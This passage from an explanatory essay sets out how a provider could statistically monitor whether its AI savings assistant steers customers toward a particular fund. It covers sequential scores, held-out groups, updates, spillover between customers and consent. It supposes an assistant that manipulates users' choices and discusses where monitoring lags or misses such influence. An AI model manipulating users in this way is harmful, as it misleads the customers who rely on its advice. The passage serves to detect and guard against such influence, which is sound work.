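If the assistant has no effect, both results are equally likely and the average factor is 1. Ville's inequality, used earlier to limit belief in false claims, then implies that the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the provider checks it. If the assistant raises the chance by 0.02, the score reaches 20 after about 7,500 pairs on average, though about one run in five takes more than 11,000.

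The provider can commit in advance to withdrawing the assistant if the score reaches 20. Since the test measures only choices, the provider would also have to withdraw an assistant that caused the same rise through good advice.

A low score doesn't show that the assistant is safe, because the trial may be too small. To show safety, the provider needs a second score that starts from the opposite assumption, that the rise is 0.05 or more. With the page's rate at 0.50, the provider multiplies this score by 0.52/0.55 for each pair in which only the assistant's user chose A, and by 0.48/0.45 for each pair in which only the page's reader did. If the true rise is 0.02, this score reaches 20 after about 3,300 pairs on average. Until then, the provider could restrict the assistant to customers in the trial.

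Updates make monitoring harder. After 10,000 pairs with a harmless version, the first score has typically fallen to about 0.02. If an update then raises the chance by 0.02, the alarm takes about 17,500 more pairs on average. Restarting the score at 1 with each version brings this back to 7,500, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The second score has to restart too, because evidence that the old version was safe doesn't show that the new one is.

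### What a held-out group misses

A trial detects harm only after it has affected some customers. With equal groups of 9,800, a rise of 0.02 means about 200 more customers choose fund A before the provider has its result. If the provider holds out only one customer in 20, about 98,000 customers use the assistant in that time, and nearly 2,000 more choose fund A. The scores also measure only an average, so they can't show how many customers the assistant harmed or whether it influenced a few people very strongly.

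Customers also talk to each other. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which Facebook showed messages encouraging people to vote to 61 million users in 2010. About 60,000 more people voted because they saw the messages, and another 280,000 because their friends had seen them. If the savings assistant raises its users' chance of choosing A by 0.05, and those users raise the held-out group's chance by 0.03 by talking to friends in it, the trial shows a rise of only 0.02. The provider can randomise whole households or workplaces instead of individuals, but it then needs more customers, because people who live or work together tend to choose alike.

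Measuring slow changes requires a held-out group that lasts as long as the guarantee. It must consist of new customers, since withdrawing the assistant from existing ones may leave its past influence in place, as Gauthier and colleagues suspect happened with X's algorithm. But customers who spend years without the assistant may ask another company's chatbot about the funds. People in Meta's chronological group, for example, spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, according to Iyer. The experiment would then compare the assistant with its competitors rather than with the neutral page.

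The control condition can also change during a trial. Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the chronological-feed experiment, so the control group didn't use one fixed algorithm. Outside researchers may not know that a company has made such changes.

Finally, people have to agree to take part, and few do. Only 1.3% of the Facebook users who saw the invitation to the study of reshared posts consented. If the most trusting customers are especially likely or unlikely to join, the result won't hold for everyone else. Consent also limits what researchers can reasonably test. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content because they thought an increase might harm people, so their experiment can't show what an increase would have done.

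### Chat assistants

Developers have already taken part in trials of chat assistants. OpenAI collaborated on the 28-day study of daily conversations with an AI, and Google DeepMind ran the nine studies of manipulative cues. These studies recruited participants for a fixed time. Under a running guarantee, a company would keep studying its product's ordinary customers and commit to acting on the result. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain effects on people's behaviour, but it doesn't require companies to run experiments that would detect them.

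A company can easily randomise access to its own assistant. Outsiders have fewer options, because a browser extension can reorder a list of posts but can't produce the reply that a different assistant would have written. They could pay people to use a particular assistant, or none, much as Gauthier and colleagues paid people to use a particular feed. About 85% of those participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most of the time or always. The researchers would also need people whom chat assistants haven't already influenced, and they are becoming harder to find now that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week.
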